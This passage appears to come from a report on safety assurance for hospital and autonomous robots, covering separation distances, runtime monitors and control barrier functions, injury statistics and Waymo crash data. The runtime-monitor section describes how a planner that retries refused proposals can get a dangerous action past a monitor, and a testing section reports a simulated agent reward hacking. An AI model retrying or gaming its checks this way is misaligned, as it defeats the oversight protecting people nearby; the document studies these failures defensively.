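The separation formula can also be stricter than necessary. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual assumption that the person keeps moving at a constant speed, because it makes robots stop unnecessarily. They use measurements of the person's acceleration to predict how close the person will come while the robot brakes. The robot wastes less time, but its safety then depends on measuring acceleration accurately.

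The hospital can borrow the formula, but using it would not show that the robots comply with the standard. Hartmann and colleagues report that the part of the 2025 edition for robot manufacturers excludes healthcare robots, service robots that interact with the public, and applications with mobile platforms. It was written for factories, where employers can train workers and keep children out.

### When somebody runs

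If a child runs through the corridor at 3 m/s, the person's term rises from 1.12 m to 2.10 m and the total from 1.87 m to 2.85 m. The proof for 1.87 m remains valid, but it assumes that people move at no more than 1.6 m/s, so it does not cover the running child.

If the child runs straight at a robot that starts to react at 1.87 m, they collide about half a second later, with the robot still moving at about 0.4 m/s, or 0.6 m/s if intrusion and measurement error have used up the whole allowance. A distance of 2.85 m would ensure only that the robot had stopped by the time the child ran into it at 3 m/s. The collision would be only slightly gentler, because most of the speed is the child's. Keeping 2.85 m from everyone would also bring back the freezing robot problem in a corridor 2.4 m wide.

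Another assumption, that the robot can see everyone it could hit, fails at doorways. A visitor walking at 1.6 m/s out of a doorway 0.3 m away would reach the robot in 0.19 s, before it began to brake, so the robot could not be guaranteed to stop in time at any speed. Slowing to 0.75 m/s at doorways gives only static safety, so it would not protect a visitor who kept walking. Keeping the robot further from doors would help more. At 1.5 m, with the full allowance for error, it could meet the passive safety condition at about 0.74 m/s.

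### What limits these methods

Model checking becomes harder as the model grows, because each new detail multiplies the number of possible states. Under the hazard analysis, the hospital robot had to wait until nobody had touched it for 2 s. Counting those 2 s in tenths of a second would turn the eight-state model into one with 8 × 21 = 168 states. Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven models of their welding cell, adding one hazard at a time, and the last had more than 12,000 states in which at least one hazard was active.

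Engineers keep models small by omitting details. The final handover model of Webster and colleagues had only 15,623 states, and a laptop could build it in about 70 seconds. But it did not represent speeds or distances, so it could not be used to check a requirement that the robot start at restricted speed. The robot broke that requirement in 20 of the 98 trial runs with usable data. Theorem proving does not require enumerating states, but somebody has to find the right invariant, and the models are still simplified. Mitsch and colleagues treat the robot as a single point and adjust the size of the obstacles to compensate.

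Learned components are a more serious problem. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, writes that neural networks are much harder for people to inspect than programs built from explicit rules. He recommends using explicit rules for high-level decisions and neural networks only for jobs such as recognising objects, with an architecture that stops their mistakes from spreading to the rest of the system.

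For the hospital robot, that means proving properties of the braking rules, with a neural network detecting people. But the proof assumes that the robot's estimate of each person's position is accurate to within a few centimetres. If the network classifies a patient crouching beside a trolley as luggage, there is no position error to put in the formula, because the robot has not detected a person. Researchers can check some properties of neural networks, such as whether two images that look identical to a person could receive different labels. Luckcuck considers this a key test of correctness, but a network could pass it and still miss crouching patients every time.

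Some requirements are hard to write precisely enough to prove. In the handover study, the robot was supposed to let go if "the human is ready". In the simulator, this was checked using the robot's sensor readings, and there were no failures in 446 runs. In the trials, observers judged readiness by watching the people, and the robot failed 10 times in 98. The formal model also defined a handover as successful once the robot let go, even if the person then dropped the object.

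The requirement "Do not frighten patients" is even harder to prove. Engineers can replace it with a speed limit near people, such as 0.5 m/s within 2 m, and prove that the robot stays within it, but they need evidence from patients to know whether the limit is low enough to avoid frightening them.

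## Enforcing limits while the agent runs

A speed limit near people only helps if the robot obeys it, but the software that plans its movements may be a neural network that nobody can verify. Engineers can put a much simpler program, called a *runtime monitor*, between the planner and the wheels. The monitor checks the robot's state and each planned action. If an action would break the limit, the monitor blocks it and triggers a *fallback*, such as braking.

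### A simple supervisor for a complex agent

The best-known version of this design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. An unverified controller runs the system while it is well within safe limits, and a verified one takes over when the system gets close to those limits.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a system saved a student pilot in May 2016. He passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system, which the air force had begun installing in 2014, detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unverified controller here, and the system could take over without information about why he had stopped flying.

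Because the monitor works without knowing the planner's internals, engineers can verify it separately. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification gets no harder as the planner grows more complex and need not be repeated when the planner changes. The hospital could retrain its robots' planner every month and keep the same proof about braking. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the planner itself. If the planner kept steering robots at people, the monitor would be those people's only protection.

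### From observation to fallback

The monitor has to observe everything its rule depends on. For the hospital robot, that means the distance to the nearest person, the robot's speed, whether anyone is touching it, and the planner's latest command.

The rule must trigger the fallback before the robot reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the crash. A state is safe only if the system's brakes can still keep it from breaking the limit. For the hospital robot at full speed, that means keeping the separation distance of 1.87 m.

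Braking is the obvious fallback, though slowing down or taking another route may also work. Engineers have to prove that the chosen fallback will still be available when the monitor switches to it. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 s and a person is 2.0 m away. The robot could stop in time if it braked now, but by the next check the gap could shrink by 0.26 m, leaving 1.74 m, too little to stop in. The monitor therefore has to block a full-speed command at 2.0 m. If it approves only commands after which the fallback will still work, the availability of the fallback is an invariant.

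Some fallbacks, such as a planned swerve, are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one case study, neural networks flying groups of simulated F-16s occasionally produced unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

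*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions that must hold if the planner is to be replaced without redoing the safety argument. One is that the planner can reach the motors only through the monitor. Another concerns planners that retry after a refusal. Suppose a monitor tests each proposal separately and wrongly approves 5% of dangerous ones. If every proposal is dangerous and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty.

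Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have the monitor work out all permitted actions before it considers any proposal. The hospital's monitor could calculate a maximum speed from one estimate of where the person is. If the estimate is good, the agent cannot get a dangerous speed approved by trying repeatedly.

### Control barrier functions

A monitor that can only allow a command or slam on the brakes makes for a jerky robot. A *control barrier function* lets it slow the robot gradually instead. The function, h, is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The monitor permits a command only if

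dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it nears zero, it has to level off, so it never becomes negative. If the planner's command fails the test, the monitor substitutes the closest command that passes.

Suppose the robot is driving straight towards somebody who is standing still, and has to stay at least 0.5 m away. Let h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance in metres. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the inequality becomes

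v ≤ γ(d − 0.5)

With γ = 1 per second, the monitor allows the robot up to 1.5 m/s when it is 2 m away, so it can travel at its usual 1.0 m/s. The monitor cuts its speed to 0.5 m/s at 1 m and to 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m. With γ = 5, the robot would continue at full speed until it was 0.7 m away. It would then need 0.25 m to stop, even with no reaction delay, but would have only 0.2 m.

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the condition becomes v ≤ γ(d − 0.5) − 1.6. With γ = 1 and 2 m between them, the highest permitted speed is −0.1 m/s, so the robot has to back away. If a wall behind it prevents this, no command satisfies the inequality and the guarantee no longer holds.

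Engineers can avoid this by instead defining h as the distance to the person minus the distance that passive safety requires. Under full braking, h then stays constant, as in the proof for the robot and the wall, so the inequality holds. Braking is therefore always a permitted command, leaving aside the reaction delay.

### Limits on force and energy

For close work such as handing over a jug, engineers can use the mode in the industrial standards that allows limited contact, called power and force limiting (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022, *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*). Each part of the person's body has its own force limit.

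Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. The energy that the spring has to absorb is

E = ½μv², with μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

where v is the speed at which they meet, m₁ is the mass of the robot's moving part and m₂ is the mass that the body part contributes. A spring of stiffness k that absorbs this energy pushes back with a peak force of F = v√(μk).

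Suppose the force limit for the chest is 140 N, and the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and behaves like a mass of 40 kg. A robot arm with a moving mass of 4 kg may then touch it at up to 0.46 m/s, which corresponds to an energy of about 0.4 J. If the whole robot weighs 60 kg and rolls into someone's chest, the speed limit is 0.18 m/s.

In the arm's case, the force peaks about 0.02 s after contact, but the robot takes 0.2 s to react. A force sensor therefore cannot reduce the peak force, and the monitor has to limit the speed before contact. The sensor is still needed in case the robot traps somebody against a wall, because the motors could otherwise keep pushing.

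The formula covers only injury at the point of contact. A steady push well below 140 N could knock over a patient on crutches, so the hospital would need a lower limit for sustained pushes.

### Three supervisors and their evidence

Gleirscher and colleagues generate supervisors automatically. Their case study is the welding cell that Gleirscher and Calinescu modelled earlier. Engineers list the hazards, the possible responses to each, and the conditions for resuming work. A program then searches the possible supervisors for those with the best balance of risk, productivity and nuisance to the worker. A model checker checks properties such as whether the supervisor responds to every hazard it detects.

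In the model, a supervisor raised the average chance of getting out of a hazardous state without an accident from 87% to 97%. The average counts every hazardous state equally, however rarely it occurs, so it does not give an accident rate for a working day. In the worst state, the chance was 63% with or without the supervisor. The researchers had no accident data for the cell and had to guess the probabilities.

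They then ran the supervisor's code in a detailed simulation of the cell. It handled every hazard correctly in 100 runs in which a worker reached across the bench and then walked to the welder. When they added a second worker, the supervisor did not respond to him, and the welder stayed on while he stood beside it. The model had assumed only one worker. The pandemic kept the researchers out of the laboratory, so they did not test the supervisor on the physical cell.

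Even if the design is correct, the code may not match it. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) proposes a set of tests that can show, under certain assumptions, that the generated code is entirely correct. The researchers check the tests by planting errors in the code and seeing whether the tests catch them.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built Safe-ROS for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. A small agent monitors the laser scanner and sends a stop signal when an obstacle is within 5 cm. A separate program then replaces the planner's commands with a speed of zero. In laboratory tests on the real robot, the researchers moved cones and barrels into its path, and it stopped every time. They did not test it with people.

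A model checker proved that whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that it has stopped, but the proof sets no deadline. The agent also forms this belief as soon as it sends the stop signal, without measuring whether the wheels are still turning. A second proof shows that a stop signal always overrides the planner, but it covers a model of the override program, not the Python code on the robot. The 5 cm threshold also would not suit every machine. The hospital robot needs 0.45 m to stop, so at full speed it would hit the obstacle.

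Rashid (2026), in *LEANSAFEHRC*, closes the gap between model and code by writing a monitor in Lean 4, a language in which proofs apply directly to the program itself. The monitor compares distance, speed and contact force with set thresholds, rates the risk as safe, warning, danger or emergency, and makes the robot continue, slow down, stop or make an emergency stop. Rashid proved that the robot continues unrestricted only when the rating is safe, and that the monitor always chooses the mildest response its policy permits.

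Rashid ran the monitor on seven invented situations, with no robot or live sensors. The theorems hold for any thresholds, even a stopping distance of 1 cm. Whoever installs the monitor has to choose suitable thresholds.

### How supervisors fail

In one of Rashid's seven situations, nobody is present, and the monitor correctly lets the robot continue. If the sensors had missed someone, the monitor would still have let the robot continue, without violating any of the theorems.

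Engineers can make a monitor more cautious when its sensors are unsure, but Wan and colleagues proved that there is a limit to how much this helps. Suppose two situations call for different decisions, such as a patient crouching in the robot's path and a bag that it could safely nudge aside. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance of approving a dangerous action, β is the chance of failing to permit a useful one, and δ measures how well the sensors can tell the situations apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0.9 and the hospital accepts a 0.1% chance of approving a dangerous action, the robot will stop needlessly for at least 9.9% of such bags. Better software cannot get below this figure if the sensor readings stay the same.

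A monitor can also share a fault with the agent it supervises. Suppose the planner and the monitor each miss one person in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person one time in a million. If a tenth of each one's misses come from a shared cause, such as a dirty lens, both miss the same person about one time in 10,000, 100 times as often. In Safe-ROS, the agent and the planner use the same laser scanner and computer. Benjumea and colleagues call this a compromise for a prototype and want the two systems to be fully separate. *GURU* reports that in nuclear plants, the main concern about simultaneous failures is software faults shared by identical copies, and that the established defence is to build the copies differently. The hospital could give the monitor its own scanner and have a different team write its software.

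False alarms are also dangerous. If each of the 100 robots checks for people ten times a second during a ten-hour day, the fleet makes 36 million checks, and one false alarm per million would cause 36 needless stops a day. Nurses who keep having to restart robots may learn to override the monitor or tape over a sensor, after which the proofs no longer apply.

Milder responses should make this less tempting. In Gleirscher and colleagues' model, the cell scored 64 for productivity with no supervisor, 37 with a supervisor that stopped the machines at every hazard, and 51 with the most productive supervisor, which slowed the robot or limited its force where it could. That supervisor carried more risk than the one that always stopped the machines. The hospital could also record every override and limit a robot to a very low speed while its monitor is off.

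Stopping can itself be dangerous, but Gleirscher and colleagues' model gave a risk score of zero to the supervisor that always stopped. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) likewise assumed that stopping a mobile factory robot carried no risk, though it caused the longest delay. That may be reasonable in a factory cell that a trained worker can leave. In a hospital, a stopped robot can block a patient's way, and one that stops while pressing a patient's hand against a bed rail keeps the hand trapped. Moving after a stop can be worse, as in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi stopped and then pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

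The hospital's engineers therefore need different fallbacks for different situations. The robot should stay still if a patient is leaning on it, back away if it has trapped her hand, and move aside slowly if it is blocking a theatre door. Each fallback needs its own sensors and its own proof, and each one added makes the monitor harder to verify.

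## Evidence from testing and operation

Proofs and monitors depend on numbers that engineers measure in tests, such as how strongly the brakes work under load and how often the touch sensor misses a light touch. Engineers can also test the hospital's claim by running the robots and counting serious injuries. But the claim allows only one serious injury per million robot-hours, so even a fleet with several times that injury rate could run for months without one.

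### Three million hours without an injury

Suppose serious injuries happen independently of each other at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of none in T hours is then e^(−rT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, engineers need a record so clean that a fleet with a rate of r would achieve it by luck at most 5% of the time:

e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

To support a claimed rate of one serious injury per million hours, the robots have to run for 3 million hours without causing one. That would take 100 robots 1,250 days around the clock, or just over eight years at ten hours a day.

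If one injury occurs, the trial must be long enough that a fleet exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of causing at most one. Solving e^(−rT)(1 + rT) = 0.05 gives rT ≈ 4.74, so the hospital needs about 4.7 million hours, which adds two years to the round-the-clock trial. The engineers should also decide in advance how many injuries the trial will allow. If they plan for none and extend the trial when one happens, a fleet exactly at the limit has nearly an 8% chance of passing overall, instead of 5%.

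A safe fleet can easily fail such a trial. If the robots' true injury rate were half the limit, they would have only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without an injury. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance would be 74%.

The calculation also assumes that the robots and the people around them stay the same. If the hospital retrains the planner every month, the robots together run each version for about 30,000 hours, at ten hours a day each. A month without injuries supports only a rate below one per 10,000 hours, which is 100 times the limit. Adding the months together assumes that no new version is more dangerous than the earlier ones. Evidence also builds up more slowly for people the robots rarely meet. If wheelchair users account for 4% of encounters, supporting the same injury rate per encounter for them takes 25 times as long, or about 85 years with the robots running around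 the clock.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) brought this argument into the debate about driverless cars. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars did no worse than human drivers on that measure.

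A larger fleet gathers the evidence sooner. Kalra (2016) calculated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and called widespread deployment "the true test". But if those cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill about 30 people over that distance unless somebody stopped them first.

### Ways to need fewer hours

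The hospital's engineers will have some evidence before the trial starts, such as proofs, brake tests and perhaps records from an older fleet. They can use it to set a Bayesian prior, which assigns a probability to each possible injury rate, and then update these probabilities as the robots run. However, it is hard to justify a probability for every possible rate, and an optimistic prior can determine the result.

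*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have applied to driverless cars, requires engineers to state only how confident they are that the rate meets some target. They then use the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

Suppose they are 90% confident that the rate is no more than 0.1 per million hours, a tenth of the limit. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.1 and the other 10% just above 1. After T million hours without an injury, the probability that the fleet meets its limit is at least

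0.9e^(−0.1T) / (0.9e^(−0.1T) + 0.1e^(−T))

This reaches 95% confidence after about 830,000 hours, or 346 days around the clock. The reduction in hours comes entirely from the engineers' initial 90% confidence. If they start at only 50%, they need 3.3 million hours, slightly more than under the simple rule. They therefore have to defend the 90% as carefully as the trial. Five proofs that all assume nobody walks faster than 1.6 m/s justify little more confidence than one.

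An injury during the trial also increases the number of hours required. An extremely safe robot would hardly ever injure anyone, so an injury is strong evidence that the robot is not extremely safe. To get any result after an injury, the engineers have to set a lower limit on the injury rate that such a robot could have. If they set it at 0.01 per million hours, one injury raises the requirement to about 5.4 million hours, compared with 4.7 million under the simple rule.

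Another approach is to count near misses, which are much more common than injuries. The hospital could count every time a robot passes within 0.3 m of somebody at more than 0.5 m/s. If one near miss in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, the limit corresponds to one near miss per 1,000 hours. The fleet could support that rate with 3,000 hours without a near miss, which takes three days. This approach also assumes that the ratio of 1,000 to one is right and stays the same after every change to the robots. The ratio must hold for every type of injury too, but a patient who falls because the robot she is leaning on drives away may have had no near miss beforehand.

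Engineers can also limit a simulation to the rare situations in which injuries are most likely. Suppose somebody steps out close in front of a robot once in every 10,000 doorways it passes. An ordinary simulation would spend nearly all its time on uneventful doorways. If every run starts with someone stepping out, and one run in 1,000 ends in a serious injury, the risk is one in 10 million per doorway. A robot that passes ten doorways an hour would cause one serious injury per million hours from this type of accident alone, which is as many as the hospital allows from all types combined.

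This saves a lot of computing, but the risk estimate depends on the figure of one in 10,000 being accurate. If people actually step out five times as often, the risk is five times as high. The engineers also have to assume that the injury rate in simulated collisions matches the rate in real ones, and that they have not left out any important situations.

Showing that a system is unsafe takes far less test time than supporting a claim that it is safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system demonstrated 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations that the researchers had not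 known about.

### Simulated people who search for collisions

Engineers can train a simulated person to find dangerous situations instead of listing them by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) used this method to test a mobile robot that carries parts around a car factory. The robot's controller predicted where the worker would go, and in most of the tests a laser scanner stopped the robot if anything came too close. The simulated worker could walk at up to 1.5 m/s and turn at will, and an algorithm learned by trial and error which movements led to collisions. The researchers did not count cases in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

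In 24 of 27 comparisons by Huck and colleagues, the better of two trained versions of the worker caused more collisions than a worker that moved at random. In one case, the worker exploited a gap between the areas that the laser scanner covered. But when they sorted the collisions into nine types, the trained worker had mostly found more examples of each type and only slightly more types than the random one.

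The trained worker also did not always do what the researchers intended. In one version, it earned a small reward at every moment for being near the moving robot and a large one for a collision, so it could keep collecting small rewards by staying close without ever colliding. Huck and colleagues report that such *reward hacking* can severely hamper the search. Rewarding only the riskiest moment of each run worked better.

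A search like this can find possible collisions but cannot estimate how often they would happen, because people on a ward do not try to get hit. The hospital's engineers would have to judge whether a patient might accidentally make the movements that led to each collision. Finding no collisions is reassuring only if the same search has found faults that the engineers deliberately planted in the robot's software.

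### Checking the simulator

Robotics researchers rely heavily on simulation. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers on testing robots and found 43 that focused on simulation and 13 on real-world tests. Friction, the way materials deform, and sensor errors all matter when a robot hands someone a jug, but according to the review, simulators have difficulty reproducing them.

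To check a simulator, engineers can run the same task in it and on the real robot, then compare the results. Webster and colleagues went further in their handover study by using model checking, simulation and physical experiments to correct one another, an approach they call corroborative verification. Physical tests exposed faults in the simulator as well as in the formal model, and the researchers corrected it in stages:

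1. The real robot picked up and carried the object 100 times and dropped it only 3 times. The simulated robot had dropped it in about 20% of runs.
2. In the trials with volunteers, some people pulled too gently for the pressure sensor to notice, and the tracking system sometimes lost the object. The simulator had not reproduced either problem.
3. The researchers put more realistic weights and motor limits into the simulator, added tracking errors, and reduced the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1. In 500 new runs, 87.8% of handovers succeeded, close to the 88% in the trials.
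4. One of those runs crashed the robot's control software, which is why the formal model came to include a crash.

If the software crashes in an average of one in 500 handovers, there is an 82% chance that 100 physical trials would include no crashes. This is a good reason to run many simulations even when a real robot is available.

The researchers had adjusted the simulator, like the formal model, to match the trials, so the close agreement is weak evidence. Some of the simulator's errors also cancelled out, because it produced too many tracking failures (4.2% instead of 3.1%) and slightly too few pressure failures (6.5% instead of 7.1%). Correct predictions of new trials with different people would be stronger evidence. Hospital patients would probably do worse than the volunteers, because eight of the ten volunteers worked or studied in robotics and all ten practised until they had succeeded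 three times in a row.

A simulator that is accurate for one requirement can also be unable to test another. One requirement limited the speed of the robot's hand within 10 cm of a person. The simulated hand never came that close in 500 runs, so the simulation could not test the requirement. The researchers could check it 90 times in the physical trials. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the simulation and the physical trials on the success rate does not imply agreement on the other requirements.

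Simulations of rare events are the hardest to check because there are few real examples to compare them with. The hospital could measure how hard patients pull on a jug, but it cannot ask them to fall, so its engineers would have to use data from crash-test dummies or medical records and allow for a large error.

In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report of a 2024 workshop, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in other projects. They compare the evidence for 11 autonomous systems, including the handover robot, a drone that inspects mines and software that helps to assess emergency patients. The evidence consists mainly of proofs, simulations, monitors and laboratory tests. The comparison does not list data on harm in service for any of the 11 systems.

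Most of the unsolved problems reported for these projects concern the move from testing to real-world use. A robot arm for removing space debris met requirements in simulation that its physical hardware could not always meet. The software for emergency patients still needed evaluation with real patients. The handover study left open whether the corroborative approach would work beyond such a narrow task. The organisers chose these projects to prompt discussion, so they are not a representative sample, but they include work by many of the leading researchers in the field.

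### Waymo's 271 million miles

Robotaxis have a much longer record. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It includes crashes regardless of fault, so a collision like the one in Santa Monica counts as an injury crash.

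| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

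The first three pairs of counts follow from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says its cars avoided. The intervals treat Waymo's crashes as random events with a constant rate and the human figures as exact, so they cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not error from a badly chosen benchmark.

Waymo built the benchmark from police crash reports and traffic data for the counties where it operates. It left out motorways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

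The location matters more. Waymo's cars had fairly similar injury crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark was 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles. The reduction was therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Neither figure shows how much safer the cars would be in a town with careful drivers and quiet roads.

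Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, whereas British regulators chose a careful and competent driver as their benchmark. Waymo explains that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is difficult to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It does cite a study with the insurer Swiss Re that included a stricter comparison. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving 2018 to 2021 models. The safety features of newer cars therefore explain little of the difference.

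### Independent checks

Waymo has an interest in the result, but outside researchers can repeat much of the analysis because US operators have to report crashes to the federal regulator and Waymo publishes its mileage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did so in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. Operators have had to report even trivial scrapes, which human drivers rarely report, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They considered only 22% definitely or possibly worth reporting.

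On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. Collision Repair Mag reports that they had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles. Their rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo's own comparison shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two studies count different types of crash over different years, so both figures could be right. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but its cars had driven only 555,000 miles there, so that figure is based on a few crashes at most.

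Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a weakness in the federal data. Many robotaxis are empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to injure. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 14% of crashes with an empty car injured somebody, compared with 44% of those with a passenger on board. The figure for human drivers was 66%. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes.

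Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a good reply because it shows that the cars have fewer violent crashes as well as fewer occupants. But the empty journeys still matter, because somebody choosing between a robotaxi and their own car would want to know the risk to people inside the robotaxi.

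The other weakness is that operators write the accounts of their own crashes. Jang used an AI model to classify, from these accounts, which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Among crashes for which the federal form named a police agency, the model classified 46% as ones a reasonable person would not have reported, because the account never mentioned the police. Teoh and colleagues read similar accounts and may also have missed some reportable crashes, although they counted every crash with a recorded airbag deployment. Even if they missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate would still be about 37% lower than human drivers'.

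Teoh and colleagues' results suggest that robotaxis do not cause extra rear-end crashes by braking abruptly. Human drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into each other, and Waymo's cars ran into others 91% less often than human drivers did. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit them. Waymo's lower rates suggest that this ratio is high because driverless cars rarely run into others, rather than because others often run into them.

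Together, these studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers on the city streets where the cars operate. The size of the reduction is less certain.

### Harms the record cannot resolve

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes and does not report them separately. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's mileage would be just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for. With one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles.

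The serious-injury figure is also fragile because it depends on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the severity, and lists it as "unknown" if it cannot get a report. If even one serious-injury crash was left out for this reason, including it would raise the total by a third, although the reduction would still be over 90%.

Estimating Waymo's serious injuries from its minor ones would not have worked well. Human drivers had 58 serious crashes for every 1,024 injury crashes. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes predicts about ten serious ones, more than three times the number recorded. For another system, the same method could predict too few.

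The totals also combine many versions of Waymo's software, so they provide little evidence about the newest one. They exclude motorway driving, and the cities in the comparison get very little snow. Another limitation, raised by analysts, is that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Finally, the comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. Police records usually leave out vehicles that made no contact, so including them for Waymo alone would be unfair. The comparison therefore omits a cyclist who swerves to avoid a robotaxi and breaks an arm. If the hospital kept its injury records the same way, it would miss the patient on crutches who flinches and falls, even though its safety claim covers her.

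## Agents built on general-purpose AI models

Waymo's cars do one job, driving, and the company has counted their crashes over 271 million miles. Many newer robots and software agents run on a *foundation model*, a large neural network trained on so much text, imagery and other data that it can attempt almost any task somebody describes. A single model can interpret the request, identify what is in the scene and choose an action.

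Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes asking a humanoid robot to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin. Its developers at Google DeepMind did not have to specify these steps in advance.

This flexibility undermines hazard analysis. Suppose the hospital gives its robots a foundation model so that patients can talk to them. If patients can ask for any of 50 actions with any of 200 objects in any of 30 places, there are 300,000 possible requests, and conditions such as "but don't wake her" add more. Guide words such as "early" and "late" describe departures from an intended sequence of steps, which most of these requests don't have. STPA works better because it starts from the losses to prevent, but analysts still have to think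 of the dangerous commands.

A robot that talks can also injure people without going near them. A patient about to have an anaesthetic might ask whether she can have a drink. If the robot wrongly says yes, she could vomit and choke during the operation. Another patient, who should stay in bed, could fall if the robot persuades him to get up. In both cases the robot could be stationary and 3 m away, satisfying every property about distance, speed and force. The hospital's claim still covers these injuries, because it includes injuries that don't involve contact with the robot.

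A success rate that sounds high can be far too low for a hospital. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer model in November. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A hospital robot with the same success rate, making two handovers an hour, would fail 80,000 times per million robot-hours. At most one of those failures could seriously injure someone if the robot is to stay within the limit of one serious injury per million robot-hours.

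### Google DeepMind's layers

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but together the slices help to prevent accidents. The safeguards are grouped into physical, operational and semantic ones. Semantic safeguards depend on understanding what is dangerous.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report by the company's robotics team, describes how the layers work. The robot runs two models. An *orchestrator* talks to the user, plans the task and decides when each step is complete. An action model turns each step into movement. Content policies restrict what the robot may say. The models reason about safety before acting, and low-level systems such as collision avoidance intervene when needed.

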